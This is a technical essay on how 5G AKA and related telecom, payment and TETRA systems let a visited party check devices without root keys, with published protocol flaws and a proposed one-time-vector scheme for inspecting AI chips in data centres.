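In 5G the visited network has only HXRES\*, so it can't copy the expected response. To claim a check it never ran, it would have to find the RES\* that produces this hash, and SHA-256 is designed so that no method is better than trying candidates. The toy version has only a hundred candidates, and the Japanese network would quickly find that 10, 34, 60 and 84 all produce 69. The real RES\* is 128 bits long, which makes such a search infeasible.

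The old 3G response, XRES, can be as short as 32 bits, so a visited network could have recovered it from a plain hash by trying all 4.3 billion possibilities. An ordinary computer can do that in minutes at most. XRES\* prevents this because its calculation also includes CK and IK, which total 256 secret bits that the visited network never receives.

Including the network's name in the formula also makes the vector useless to any other network. Suppose the Japanese network passes its vector to a Korean network whose name is the number 6. A phone in Seoul would answer 36, because 6 × 87 + 14 = 536, and 36 hashes to 21 instead of 69. In 4G the response would still have matched, and only the session key would have been wrong.

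A correct RES\* therefore gives the home operator good evidence that the SIM card has just answered this challenge through a phone that identified its network as the named one. It doesn't show that the phone was in Japan. Someone could relay the challenge to a transmitter in Lyon that broadcasts the Japanese network's name, and the phone there would give the same answer.

### The home operator has to be online

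Under the 5G standard, a visited network can't request several 5G AKA vectors at once or fetch them in advance. It also can't pass a 5G vector to another network, or even to another of its own authentication systems. 4G networks aren't allowed to receive 5G vectors either. If a 4G network sends its own unused vectors to a 5G network, the 5G network must discard them without processing them.

The 4G standard let 3G and 4G equipment exchange 3G vectors under certain conditions. 3GPP explains in a note that it didn't copy this into 5G because it goes against a strict separation between the two generations and because "its performance advantage is questionable".

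The new procedure needs more communication with the home operator. A 3G network that gets three vectors in one reply can authenticate the phone three times after contacting the French operator once. A 5G network has to contact the French operator twice for each authentication, once to get the vector and once to submit the response, so three authentications take six exchanges. If the link to France fails between the two exchanges, the Japanese network can confirm that the phone's response was correct but can't get the key.

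An outage in France would mainly affect newly arrived phones and those that need new keys. For phones that are already connected, a visited network can continue to use the keys and settings from an earlier authentication (the "security context"). It may also skip a new authentication when a phone returns with a valid context. If its own security policy allows, it may pass the current context to another visited network, but not earlier ones.

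The home operator must stay online, but it can revoke a vector it has already issued, which it couldn't easily do with an unused 3G vector. If it refuses to confirm a response to an old vector, the visited network doesn't get the session key. The home operator also learns about each successful authentication as it happens.

The home operator would give up part of this control if it allowed some offline checks. To let a visited network complete checks during an outage, it would have to send the session keys in advance, and the visited network could then use them before the home operator had seen any response. If the home operator sent only hashes in advance, the visited network could check the phone offline and submit the responses afterwards. 5G AKA doesn't allow this, probably because a mobile network has little use for a successful check without a key to protect the connection.

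### The home operator has to use the proof

The proof of authentication only helps if the home operator uses it. In 5G, authenticating a phone and registering its location are separate procedures. After authentication, the visited network sends the home operator a second request to register itself as the network serving the subscriber. A dishonest network could skip authentication and send only this request. 3GPP warns that an authentication protocol "by itself cannot provide protection against such fraud", and that the home operator has to link the authentication result to later procedures.

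The standard requires the authentication server to report each result to the subscriber database, along with the subscriber's identity, the time, the authentication method and the name of the visited network. The database must store the result, time and network name, but the operator decides what the database does with them when a registration request arrives.

3GPP suggests two approaches. In the simpler one, the home operator rejects a registration unless the same visited network has authenticated the subscriber recently enough, and may tell the network to authenticate the phone and try again. The operator decides what counts as recent enough. In the other, the operator sorts its roaming partners by how much it trusts them. It requires the least trusted to authenticate the phone immediately before registering it. For the middle group, it accepts a recent authentication by any network the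 subscriber has visited, since one network may have passed its security context to another. It makes no such checks on the most trusted partners.

An operator could put all its partners in the most trusted group and still follow the guidance, but it would then have almost no protection against false registrations. An operator that uses 5G AKA therefore would not necessarily catch a dishonest partner.

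### A formal analysis of the first full 5G standard

While 3GPP was finishing the 5G standard, two research groups examined 5G AKA with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols. The user describes the rules each party follows and states a security property, and Tamarin searches for a sequence of events that violates it. If the search finishes, the result is either an attack or a proof that the model allows none. The model assumes that the cryptographic functions are unbreakable, so the analysis can reveal faults in the exchange of messages but not weaknesses in SHA-256 or AES.

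Basin and colleagues analysed version 15.1.0, published in June 2018. They first extracted the security goals from 722 pages of specifications. Their model covered the subscriber, the visited network and the home operator, and allowed any number of simultaneous sessions. It included the sequence numbers and the resynchronisation procedure, which earlier models had simplified or left out. An attacker could control the radio link and, in some scenarios, take over visited networks or learn the keys of some SIM cards.

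5G's main improvement worked as long as the attacker didn't know the subscriber's K. The home operator and the phone agreed on the visited network's name and on a new session key, even when the attacker controlled the channel between the visited network and the home operator. That case matters most if the visited network is dishonest.

However, the agreement between the phone and the visited network failed. In version 15.1.0, the home operator sent KSEAF with the challenge but sent the subscriber's permanent identity only after the phone had answered. If two French travellers, Alice and Bob, registered in Tokyo at the same moment, the Japanese network could not use the specified messages to match each identity to its key. It could attach Bob's identity to Alice's key, and the French operator could then bill Bob for Alice's calls.

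3GPP had introduced this fault only a few months earlier. Up to version 0.7.1 of the draft, the home operator sent the identity and the challenge together. Version 0.8.0, in March 2018, moved the identity to the last message. As far as Basin and colleagues could tell, this was meant to withhold the identity from a possibly dishonest network until that network had proved the phone was there. The fault disappears if the channel between the two operators reliably matches each reply to its request. Basin and colleagues thought the channel probably had to do this anyway, but the standard didn't state it as a security requirement. They also proposed repeating the concealed identity next to the permanent one in the last message, so that the visited network could do the matching itself.

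Basin and colleagues found a second gap on the phone's side. The MAC in AUTN still doesn't cover the visited network's name, so the card can confirm that its home operator made the challenge but not for which network. An attacker can pass a genuine challenge to the phone under a false network name. The attacker doesn't learn the resulting key, so the deception fails as soon as the phone and the network have to use it. But the standard didn't clearly require the phone to wait until the key had been used successfully before trusting the network's name. A phone might meanwhile rely on the network's presence to work out its location or make a decision about an emergency call. They proved that the gap would close if either the home operator included the network's name in the MAC or the visited network finished by sending the phone a message authenticated with a key derived from KSEAF.

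The analysis also confirmed an old privacy problem in which an attacker can tell when a particular phone is nearby. The attacker records a challenge sent to that phone and replays it to phones in the area. The original phone reports a synchronisation failure, while any other phone reports a wrong MAC.

### Confusion between users inside the home operator

Cremers and Dehnel-Wild analysed an earlier draft, version 0.7.0, and modelled the home operator's key store and authentication server separately. They found that when the key store sent a vector to the authentication server, the message didn't identify the subscriber. Basin and colleagues couldn't have found this fault with their model because they treated the home operator as one party.

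In their attack, Bob is the criminal and has extracted the key from his own SIM card, though a security researcher at a global carrier told them that extracting it might not be necessary. He has also recorded the concealed identity that Alice's phone sent over the radio. Bob replays Alice's identity to a visited network and starts a session with his own card at about the same time, so the authentication server has two requests open. When the key store returns Bob's vector, the server may assign it to Alice's session. Bob can then answer the challenge and compute the session key, so the network accepts him as Alice and may charge her for his use. He can't read her real traffic. The sequence numbers don't prevent this attack, because only the card and the key store use them.

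Cremers and Dehnel-Wild tested nine properties, two about the secrecy of keys and seven about agreement between the parties. Only two held in the draft, the secrecy of K and the agreement between the home operator and visited network on the subscriber's identity. The researchers showed that an operator could follow the specification and still be vulnerable, but they couldn't show that any operator was, because the attack depends on timing and they had no 5G networks to try it on.

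Their main fix was to put a new random number in each request and have the recipient return it with the reply, both inside the home operator and between the two operators. This raised the number of properties that held from two to five. Adding the visited network's name to the MAC, as Basin and colleagues also proposed, brought it to nine. If the phone chose the random number, Bob could use the same one for both sessions and make the confusion more likely.

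They then let the attacker take over every visited network except the one the phone was using. With both fixes in place, no property failed, although Tamarin couldn't determine whether a session key might be replayed. This nearly removes the weakness that Zhang and Fang found in 3G. Access to the links was much more damaging. With only the random numbers added, an attacker who could read either the link between the operators or the one inside the home operator broke six of the nine properties.

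Some members of 3GPP's security group replied that the standard could leave the race between sessions to equipment vendors. The group as a whole later accepted that the race could happen and asked the group responsible for the detailed protocols whether those protocols already prevented it. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild object, rightly, that the standard should include any safeguard on which security depends. Joe-Kai Tsay and Stig Mjølsnes had published a very similar attack on 3G and 4G in 2012, between the visited network and the home operator, and none of 3GPP's replies mentioned it.

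Cremers and Dehnel-Wild also argue that relying solely on symmetric cryptography made many of these problems worse, and call this reliance "wholly inadequate in 2018". They recommend building any future version around a public-key exchange. This could let the phone and the visited network agree on a key without the home operator sending it, though they would still need a way to authenticate each other.

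### What the current standard does differently

The 2026 standard has removed the separation between key and identity that Basin and colleagues criticised. The home operator now sends KSEAF in the last message, together with the permanent identity if the phone had concealed it. The visited network and the phone each derive their next key from KSEAF and the permanent identity. If the network had attached Bob's identity to Alice's key, its next key would differ from the one on Alice's phone and the connection would fail.

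Under the current standard, the visited network must also send the phone a command protected with the new keys after the home operator has confirmed the authentication. The phone may treat the authentication as successful only after it receives a valid command. This closely resembles the second of the two changes Basin and colleagues had proposed for the gap on the phone's side.

The home operator's key store now includes the permanent identity in its reply whenever the request contained a concealed one. If the operator's authentication server received Bob's vector in reply to Alice's concealed identity, it would also receive Bob's identity, so Bob could only connect as himself. The 5G AKA procedure doesn't include the random numbers that Cremers and Dehnel-Wild proposed. When a request contains an unconcealed identity, the procedure apparently still relies on the underlying connection to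 match the reply to the request.

3GPP has not added the visited network's name to the MAC. The key store still makes AUTN by the 3G rules, so SIM cards can check it as before, while the phone does the new calculations. Phones also still report whether a challenge failed because of its MAC or its sequence number, and an attacker who replays an old challenge can use that difference to recognise a phone.

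## Other ways of lending a checker power without the root key

Besides issuing one-time vectors, a home party (the operator, bank or police network that holds the root keys) has other ways to let someone check a device without its root key. It can share no keys and verify each answer itself, lend a secondary key that works for many checks, or derive a separate key for one named service. Banks need shops to accept payment cards without holding the cards' keys, and police forces want their officers' radios to work across a border.

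### Sending every answer home

With EAP-AKA′, the alternative to 5G AKA, the SIM card does the same work but the visited network only passes messages along. If the French phone registers in Japan, 3GPP prescribes these steps:

1. The French key store makes RAND, AUTN and XRES as usual. It replaces CK and IK with two new keys, CK′ and IK′, which depend on the Japanese network's name, and gives all five values to the French authentication server.
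2. The server sends RAND and AUTN to the Japanese network, which forwards them to the phone.
3. The SIM card checks AUTN and computes RES. The phone sends RES to the Japanese network, which forwards it to France.
4. The French server compares RES with XRES. If they match, it derives the session key from CK′ and IK′ and sends it to the Japanese network with a success message for the phone.

In EAP-AKA′, the Japanese network has neither XRES nor a hash of it, so it can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one until the French operator replies, and it has to trust that reply. In 5G AKA, the hash also gives it a little protection against the French operator, which commits to one answer before the phone responds. If the phone's response matched the hash and the French operator still reported a failure, the Japanese network would know that something other than the answer was wrong.

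The home operator sees every check as it happens, and can end a visited network's access by not replying. Under an optional 5G procedure, it can also ask the visited network to authenticate a phone again. The visited network may decline under its own policy. If it accepts but can't reach the phone, it sets a flag and runs the check when the phone returns.

Payment cards with chips use a similar design, under the EMV standard that Visa, Mastercard and other card companies maintain. The bank that issued the card can derive its key from a master key and the card number, so it doesn't have to store millions of separate keys. When a customer pays in a shop:

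1. The shop's terminal sends the card the amount, the date and a random number.
2. The card adds one to its transaction counter and computes a MAC, called a cryptogram, over these values and the counter.
3. The terminal sends the data and the cryptogram to the bank through the card network.
4. The bank recomputes the MAC, checks the account and approves or refuses the payment. It can attach a MAC of its own, by which the card recognises the reply.

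Here the checker picks the challenge, so the shop can start without first contacting the bank. The bank then depends on the terminal's random numbers being unpredictable. Mike Bond and colleagues at Cambridge showed in 2012 that some terminals' numbers were predictable. A criminal with brief access to a card could collect cryptograms for numbers that a terminal would produce later, then use them at that terminal without the card. A dishonest shop can't compute a cryptogram, but it can show the customer one amount and send the card another.

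Some terminals approve small payments offline, but they can't verify the cryptogram without the bank. They normally check a public-key signature from the card instead and submit the cryptogram afterwards, so the bank can detect a false one only after the customer has left with the goods.

### Lending a secondary key

The CDMA networks that Verizon and Sprint ran in the United States until 2022 gave the home operator a choice. Each phone shared a 64-bit root key, the A-key, with its home operator. From this key and a random number, both sides computed a 128-bit secondary key called Shared Secret Data (SSD). The home operator could keep the SSD and have visited networks forward every answer, or it could lend them the SSD. A loan worked as follows:

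1. The home operator sent the phone a new random number through whichever network was serving it, and both sides computed the new SSD.
2. The phone challenged the network to show that it, or the home operator behind it, had the same SSD. This was the only time the phone authenticated the network.
3. The home operator sent the SSD to the visited network.
4. The visited network broadcast one challenge to all the phones in an area. Each phone answered with a short tag computed from half of the SSD, the challenge, its serial number, and either part of its subscriber number or the last six digits dialled. The network computed the same tag and compared them. It could also send a separate challenge to a single phone.

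The other half of the SSD produced the keys for encrypting calls. With the SSD, a visited network could check a phone any number of times without contacting the home operator, so the home operator knew it had shared the SSD but did not see the individual checks.

The SSD calculation didn't include the visited network's name. If the home operator lent the same SSD to networks in Toronto and Dallas, a dishonest employee in Toronto could impersonate the phone in Dallas. The home operator could end both loans by computing a new SSD, but it had to send the phone the random number used in the calculation. A dishonest network serving the phone could drop that message and keep its access until the phone moved to another network.

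TETRA, the radio system that police and other emergency services use in many countries, has a better version of the same idea. In its TETRA security specification, ETSI requires that only the radio and the home network's authentication centre know the root key. Even the home network's own base stations work with a temporary session authentication key, KS. Suppose a Belgian police officer drives into Germany:

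1. The Belgian authentication centre picks a random seed and computes KS from the radio's root key and the seed.
2. It combines KS with the German network's identity and a "modifier key" that the radio also has. The result is a visitor key, KSv, which it sends to Germany with the seed.
3. The German network picks a challenge of its own and sends it to the radio with the seed.
4. The radio computes KS, then KSv, then the response. The German network computes the response from its copy of KSv and compares the two.

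The earlier style of toy arithmetic shows how much the German network gains. Let the root key be 36, the seed 12, the modifier key 5 and the German network's identity 8, and keep the last two digits each time:

- KS = 36 × 12 = 432, which gives 32.
- KSv = 8 × 32 + 5 = 261, which gives 61.
- The response to challenge 47 is 61 × 47 = 2,867, which gives 67.

The German network can now compute the answer to any challenge. The answer to 29, for example, is 69, the last two digits of 61 × 29 = 1,769. The network could therefore fill a log with successful checks of a radio that never left Brussels. But its key wouldn't work in the Netherlands, because the radio uses a different key there. If the Dutch network's identity is 6, the radio computes 6 × 32 + 5 = 197 and uses the last two digits, 97, as its key.

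This protection is optional. If the modifier key is all zeros, or the radio or its home network doesn't support one, the home network sends KS unmodified. An employee in Germany who copied the unmodified session keys could build a transmitter that posed as the Belgian network, because the radio would derive the same keys from the seed whatever network name the transmitter broadcast. 3G has the same weakness, but here the stolen keys work for more than one exchange.

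Withdrawing a TETRA key is also awkward. The challenge and seed sent to the radio contain no counter or date, so the radio can't detect whether a seed is old. The home network can replace the modifier key over the air, which should make visitor keys computed with the old one useless. Otherwise it would have to replace the radio's root key.

Lending a secondary key, unlike sending one-time vectors, also requires sharing an algorithm, because a TETRA or CDMA network that receives the key has to compute the response itself. ETSI therefore maintains standard algorithms for TETRA. In 2022 it still released them only to organisations that signed a confidentiality undertaking, but in November 2023 it announced that it would make them public.

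### A separate key for each named service

Mobile operators can also use SIM cards to authenticate customers to outside services, such as a video company or a bank's website. In the Generic Bootstrapping Architecture (GBA), which 3GPP developed for 3G, the phone first runs AKA with a server at the home operator, and both sides keep the resulting key. The phone then contacts the service and gives it a reference number for that key. The service sends the number to the home operator's server, which derives a new key from the stored key and the service's name and sends it to the service. The phone makes the same calculation, so the phone and the service share a key that no other service has.

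According to itecspec's *Generic Bootstrapping Architecture* (GBA), an online copy of the 3GPP specification, the home operator's server can supply key material to several services after a single run of AKA, and it decides how long that material lasts. The phone also keeps track of the lifetime. Itecspec's *Generic Bootstrapping Architecture; Ub interface* requires the server to delete sessions when they become invalid. Few handsets ever supported GBA.

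The 5G successor, AKMA, drops the extra run of AKA and builds on the authentication that the phone has already done to join the network. ETSI's *Authentication and Key Management for Applications (AKMA)* (2025) sets out the exchange:

1. After a successful 5G authentication, the phone and the home operator each derive an anchor key, KAKMA, and an identifier for it from KAUSF.
2. The phone contacts the service and sends it the identifier.
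3. The service sends the identifier and its own name to the home operator. An outside service has to go through a gateway, which verifies the name and decides whether the service may have a key.
4. The home operator checks whether the phone is roaming and whether its policy allows the service there. If so, it derives the service's key, KAF, and sends it with an expiry time.
5. The service and the phone use KAF to authenticate each other and protect their connection.

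Leaving out constants, the two keys are:

- KAKMA = KDF(KAUSF; subscriber's permanent identity)
- KAF = KDF(KAKMA; service's domain name, security protocol)

The service can use KAF to check the phone any number of times without the home operator being online. The home operator can also withhold the subscriber's identity, so the service doesn't need to know whose phone it is. A dishonest service could forge any message from the phone to itself, but it couldn't impersonate the phone to another service, because each service's name produces a different key. The home operator sees which services ask for keys, and when, but not what they do with them.

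The expiry time is a weak control. The formula for KAF contains no date, so if the phone hasn't authenticated to the network again since the last request, a renewed key is identical to the expired one. ETSI points this out in a note. The home operator gives the expiry time to the service, but a dishonest service could ignore it. To get a different key, the home operator has to trigger a new authentication of the phone. Even then, the service may use the old key until its current session ends or the key expires.

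The home operator can also delete its own record of the anchor key, which stops it from issuing further keys but doesn't remove those it has already sent. If the phone moves to a country where the operator's policy forbids AKMA, the operator can notify services that have asked to be told, and each service then decides whether to stop. These controls are enough for a cooperative business partner, but the home operator can't force a hostile one to give up its key at a time the operator chooses.

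### Choosing an arrangement

The following table compares these systems with 3G vectors and with handing over the root key.

| What the checker gets | Checks allowed | Works offline | What a dishonest checker could forge | How the home party withdraws access | What the home party sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the root key | no limit | yes | any response, to anyone | replaces the root key in the device | nothing |
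| One-time vectors (3G) | one per vector | yes, until the vectors go stale | one successful check per vector | refuses new vectors; old ones lapse later | requests for vectors, and reported failures |
| Nothing; it forwards answers (EAP-AKA′, bank cards) | as many as the home party will verify | no | no response that the home party would accept | stops replying | every check |
| SSD (CDMA) | no limit until the SSD changes | yes | any response, to any network with the same SSD | computes a new SSD with the phone | the loan, but not the checks |
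| Visitor key (TETRA) | no limit | yes | any response to itself; with unmodified keys, it could also pose as other networks | replaces the modifier key or root key | the loan, but not the checks |
| Named-service key (GBA, AKMA) | no limit during the key's lifetime | yes, once it has the key | any message from the device to itself | refuses further keys and triggers a new authentication | requests for keys, but not the checks |

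Nobody designed these systems for inspections, so matching them to different kinds of inspection is a matter of judgement. One-time vectors fit a single visit best, because the inspector can collect them beforehand and doesn't need a connection on the day. After the visit, the inspector has at most a few unused vectors, while a lent key might keep working for months. The home party has to accept that the inspector could invent one result per vector. If it can't accept that, and the site has a reliable connection, it should verify the answers itself.

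Forwarding works well for continuous monitoring. The monitor already needs a network connection to reach distant devices, so involving the home party adds little overhead. Forwarding also prevents the monitor from filling gaps in its records with invented answers. During an outage, the monitor could issue its own challenges, as a shop's terminal does, and submit the answers later. The main disadvantage is that the home party learns when each check happens and which device is checked, so a dishonest employee there could warn the owner.

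A permanent regulator would do better with a named-service key for each device. The regulator could then choose its own challenges, check devices without telling the home party, and keep working if the home party went offline or stopped cooperating. If each country's regulator had its own keys, a leak from one wouldn't let anyone impersonate a device to the others. The home party should include an expiry date in the key formula, which AKMA doesn't do. The device would need a trustworthy clock or counter to enforce that date.

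The regulator's own records would still be weak evidence to anyone else, since the regulator could have computed every answer in them. It could use its own key for routine checks and forward the device's answers to the home party when it needed someone to confirm a result. The device would have to compute the forwarded answers with a key that the regulator doesn't hold. CDMA phones already supported both lending and forwarding, so combining the two in one device wouldn't be new.

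## An inspection of AI chips using one-time vectors, step by step

For a visit to a data centre, where one-time vectors fit best, the roles carry over from mobile roaming as follows.

| In roaming | In a chip inspection | What it has |
|---|---|---|
| SIM card | AI chip | its own root key and a record of sequence numbers |
| Home operator | Key holder | the root keys of all the chips |
| Visited network | Inspector | one-time vectors, but no root keys |
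| Person carrying the phone | Data-centre owner | the chips, but none of the secrets |

The SIM-card comparison fits the chip owner worst. The owner's counterpart is the traveller, who wants the phone to connect and has no reason to interfere with the check. An owner who has sold some of the chips wants the check to succeed despite the missing chips, and every message between the inspector and a chip passes through the owner's cables and servers. The key holder could be the chip vendor, a government office or a treaty body, and the inspector would have to trust it not to leak the answers.

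No published proposal appears to use one-time vectors to inspect AI chips, so this section extrapolates such an inspection from the mobile standards. Most parts of the inspection do appear in other work.

### Designs that come close

Some accelerators already have a key similar to a SIM card's root key. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a security design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, relies on a key that the vendor burns into each chip during manufacture. The chip then uses public-key methods to prove its identity.

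Attestation with symmetric keys exists too, mostly for small devices. In *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026), an electricity meter sends a fingerprint of its data with a MAC, and the utility checks the MAC with its own copy of the meter's key. MME Consortium's *Enabling Post Quantum Security on Non Post Quantum Devices* (2025), a promotional paper, describes a security circuit for processors that attests using only symmetric and one-way functions. *Symmetric Identity Based Device Attestation* (2020), a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, covers devices in general and has a section on "Delegation of Verification".

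The checks proposed in AI governance papers mostly use public-key cryptography. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) bases remote location checks on a private key inside the chip. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but according to the paper, it is unclear how well Nvidia has secured it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor. Tampering with the enclosure would wipe the private key that signs the chip's reports.

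### Petrie's off-switch

The nearest design for AI chips is meant to switch them off. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" through each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and stops it unless the block has recently received a licence. The main version works like this:

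1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the owner forwards it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
2. The authoriser signs the number with its private key and returns the signature as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops working at zero. The allowance also starts at zero whenever someone switches the chip on.

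Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly to check the elliptic-curve signature. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. An earlier paper by Petrie, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), proposed checking the licence in firmware. That would be quicker to deploy, but a sophisticated physical attacker would have to defeat only one target.

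In this design the chip issues the challenge and checks the regulator's answer. In an inspection, the inspector issues the challenge and the chip has to prove its identity by answering, which requires a secret of its own whichever kind of cryptography it uses. A chip that only checks licences can use a public key, so an attacker who takes it apart finds no secret to steal.

Petrie also suggests that the blocks could keep an audit log by attesting to the computations they have allowed. This is closer to an inspection, but a block that has only a public key couldn't attest to anything, because it has no secret key to sign with.

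### The version with symmetric keys

Petrie would add some blocks that use symmetric keys, in case quantum computers break the signatures. Each block has a 256-bit key stored in antifuses, which are tiny links that a high voltage sets permanently, and the authoriser has a copy of the key. The block still generates a random number, but it checks the licence with the AES-256 cipher instead of a signature. This is much closer to how a SIM card works, and a similar circuit could answer an inspector's challenges.

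Petrie's figure for the size of the AES circuit is almost certainly wrong. The paper gives 20 square micrometres (µm²) on a 40-nanometre manufacturing process, for a circuit protected against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out a key from a chip's power use or emissions. It cites *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), whose abstract gives a saving in area of at least 55% over the best comparable design, but no figure in µm². A basic logic gate on a 40-nanometre process takes up somewhat less than 1 µm², so about thirty would fit in 20 µm². Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues needed the equivalent of 2,400 gates for what they believed was the smallest AES-128 circuit at the time, before adding any protection.

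*A 4900-μm2 839-Mb/s Side-Channel Attack-Resistant AES-128 in 14-nm CMOS* (Kumar, Suresh and colleagues, 2020) describes an AES circuit protected against side-channel attacks. At 4,900 µm², the circuit is 245 times the size Petrie gives, even though it uses a much finer process. Tens of thousands of protected AES blocks might therefore take up more than the 1% of the chip that Petrie allows, although this circuit is much faster than a licence check requires and a slower one could be smaller. An inspection needs only one block per chip, and 4,900 µm² is about 0.0006% of the area of an H100.

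Petrie's last version uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 random bits, and a valid licence must contain the 50 bits at positions the block picks at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper may know half the bits. Petrie calculates that guessing the 25 unknown bits in a new licence would take about 2²⁵ attempts, or a year at one attempt a second.

That is too optimistic if the attacker can get new positions for every attempt. The attacker knows each requested bit half the time and otherwise guesses it correctly half the time, so the chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. Petrie adds a one-second delay both to picking the positions and to checking the licence. At two seconds an attempt, the attack would take about six weeks on average. An inspection could use a shared table like this, but each answer would reveal part of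 it, while a chip with one AES key can answer any practical number of challenges.

### Preparing the keys and vectors

The vendor would have to write a random 256-bit root key into a small block on each chip during manufacture and give the key holder a copy, along with the chip's serial number. The block would also need memory that keeps sequence numbers through a power cut, and a connection to the circuit that takes the firmware's fingerprint when the chip starts.

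Chips already in use don't have this block. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that verification based on features inside the chip may require replacing insecure chips, and Petrie notes that new accelerators take years to design and even longer to displace older ones. At first, the inspection would therefore cover only a small part of the world's AI chips.

Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips with the new block, and the inspector wants to check each of them every week. The key holder has to make 10,000 × 52 = 520,000 vectors a year. A full-length 3G vector is 80 bytes, so a year's supply is about 42 MB. A basic check doesn't need the two session keys, and leaving them out reduces each vector to 48 bytes and the year's supply to 25 MB. The root keys take up only 320 kB, and a laptop could compute all the vectors in seconds.

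Vodafone's change request from 2000 allowed a home operator to compute vectors before anyone asked for them. For security, a key holder could similarly keep the root keys on a computer with no network connection, compute a batch of vectors there in advance, and carry the vectors out on a memory stick.

### A visit to the data centre

An inspection with these vectors could run as follows:

1. The owner gives the inspector a list of the serial numbers of all 10,000 chips.
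2. The inspector asks the key holder for one vector for every chip on the list. This hides which chips the inspector will pick, so a dishonest employee of the key holder can't warn the owner about them.
3. For each chip, the key holder makes the vector as a 3G home operator would, except that it includes the fingerprint of the approved firmware in the calculation of the expected response.
4. At the data centre, the inspector picks 150 serial numbers at random and has the owner's management software pass the matching RAND and AUTN to each chip.
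5. The chip recovers the sequence number, checks the MAC in AUTN, and makes sure that the number is new. If either check fails, it reports an error.
6. Otherwise it records the number, computes a response from its root key, RAND and the fingerprint of its own firmware, and returns the 16-byte result.
7. The inspector compares the result with the expected response and marks the vector as used.

The earlier toy arithmetic shows what the comparison can detect. Let a chip's root key be 36, RAND be 53 and the approved firmware's fingerprint be 7. The key holder adds RAND to the fingerprint, multiplies by 38 and keeps the last two digits. This gives 38 × 60 = 2,280, so the inspector expects 80. If the owner has replaced the firmware with a version whose fingerprint is 4, the chip computes 38 × 57 = 2,166 and answers 66. If the owner has put a different chip in its place, with a root key of 47,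 that chip would compute 49 × 60 = 2,940 and answer 40. (With its own key, it would normally have rejected the MAC first.)

This arrangement also gives the owner some protection against data leaks. Petrie's blocks must send out about 10 kB of random numbers for each round of licences, and Petrie concedes that this may raise fears of secret data leaving with them, especially in data centres with no outside connection. In an inspection, the key holder has fixed the correct response before the visit, so a response that matches it can't carry any other information.

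A failed check doesn't necessarily mean the owner has cheated. If 100 of the 10,000 chips are awaiting repair, a random sample of 150 will include at least one of them in about 78% of visits. The inspector could ask to see the broken chip and test it again after the repair. A synchronisation failure can also be innocent, but only the key holder can resolve it, so an inspector without a connection can't resolve it during the visit. A wrong MAC is more suspicious because it normally means the device has a different root key.

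### How many chips to challenge

If each electronic check took one second, an inspector could challenge all 10,000 chips one after another in under three hours. A chip elsewhere could answer over a network link, so it is also worth going to the rack and looking at each chip. Sampling is more useful for this check because, at five minutes a chip, it would take 833 hours to inspect the whole data centre and 12.5 hours to inspect a sample of 150.

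Suppose that the owner has secretly sold 200 of the chips and has no way of answering for them. Each random challenge has a 98% chance of hitting a chip that is still there. The chance that all 150 do so is about 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 5%, so the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Smaller thefts are much harder to find:

| Missing chips, out of 10,000 | Chance that 150 challenges hit at least one | Challenges needed for a 95% chance |
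|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | about 150 |
| 100 | 78% | about 290 |
| 20 | 26% | about 1,390 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 9,500 |

Repeated visits increase the chance of detection. With 20 chips missing, ten weekly visits with a new sample each time would also have about a 95% chance of selecting at least one missing chip, if the owner doesn't bring the chips back. The owner mustn't learn the sample in advance, because returning 150 chips for a day is much easier than returning all of them.

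These figures cover only the chips the owner has declared. If the owner leaves a chip off the list, the inspector has no vector for it and no reason to ask for one, so the inspector should also compare the list with the vendor's sales records.

### Leftover vectors and two inspectors at once

After the visit, the inspector still has 9,850 unused vectors, which somebody could steal and use. A vector expires once the chip has accepted a later number in the same slot, but an inspector who samples 150 chips a week challenges each chip only once every 67 weeks on average, so a leftover vector could work for more than a year. It would be safer to challenge all 10,000 chips electronically every week and use the sample only to decide which ones to look at. That would use all 520,000 vectors each year.

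3GPP suggests moving to the next of 32 slots with each new batch, which would also keep vectors valid for a long time. If two inspectors each collected one batch a month, the key holder would take 16 months to return to the same slot. For chips, it would be better to give each inspector a permanent slot.

Suppose an export-control office uses slot 1, a treaty inspectorate uses slot 2, and the key holder numbers the vectors by week. A chip has accepted number 20 in slot 1 and number 19 in slot 2. In week 21, an inspector from each body brings a vector numbered 21. The chip accepts both in either order, because it compares each number only with the last number it accepted in the same slot. If the inspectorate presents an unused vector from week 18, the chip rejects it.

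An age limit makes unused vectors expire when an inspector stops coming. Suppose the chip refuses any number more than four weeks behind the newest it has accepted in any slot. The government expels the treaty inspectorate after week 21, and the inspectorate leaves with vectors for weeks 22 to 24. The export office continues its weekly checks, and once the chip has accepted number 29, it refuses all three vectors. If the export office had stopped too, the vectors would stay valid, because the chip, like a SIM card, has no clock.

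The age limit would also let one inspector lock out the other. If the key holder issued a whole year's vectors in January, the inspectorate could use number 52 in the second week. The chip would then treat the export office's number 2 as 50 weeks old and refuse it. The key holder can prevent this by issuing vectors for only four weeks at a time, so that no number is ever more than four weeks ahead of the current one.

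The chip needs a reliable way to record the numbers it has accepted. O'Gara and colleagues list monotonic counters, which can only go up, among the components for hardware checks. Petrie's antifuses could serve as such a counter because nobody can reset them. Petrie estimates that daily licences would use about 2,000 antifuse bits over five years. Weekly checks by two inspectors would use only 520 over the same period, one per inspector per week. Setting an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker might disable that supply. The chip should therefore refuse to answer until it has recorded the new number.

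### What a precomputed response can confirm

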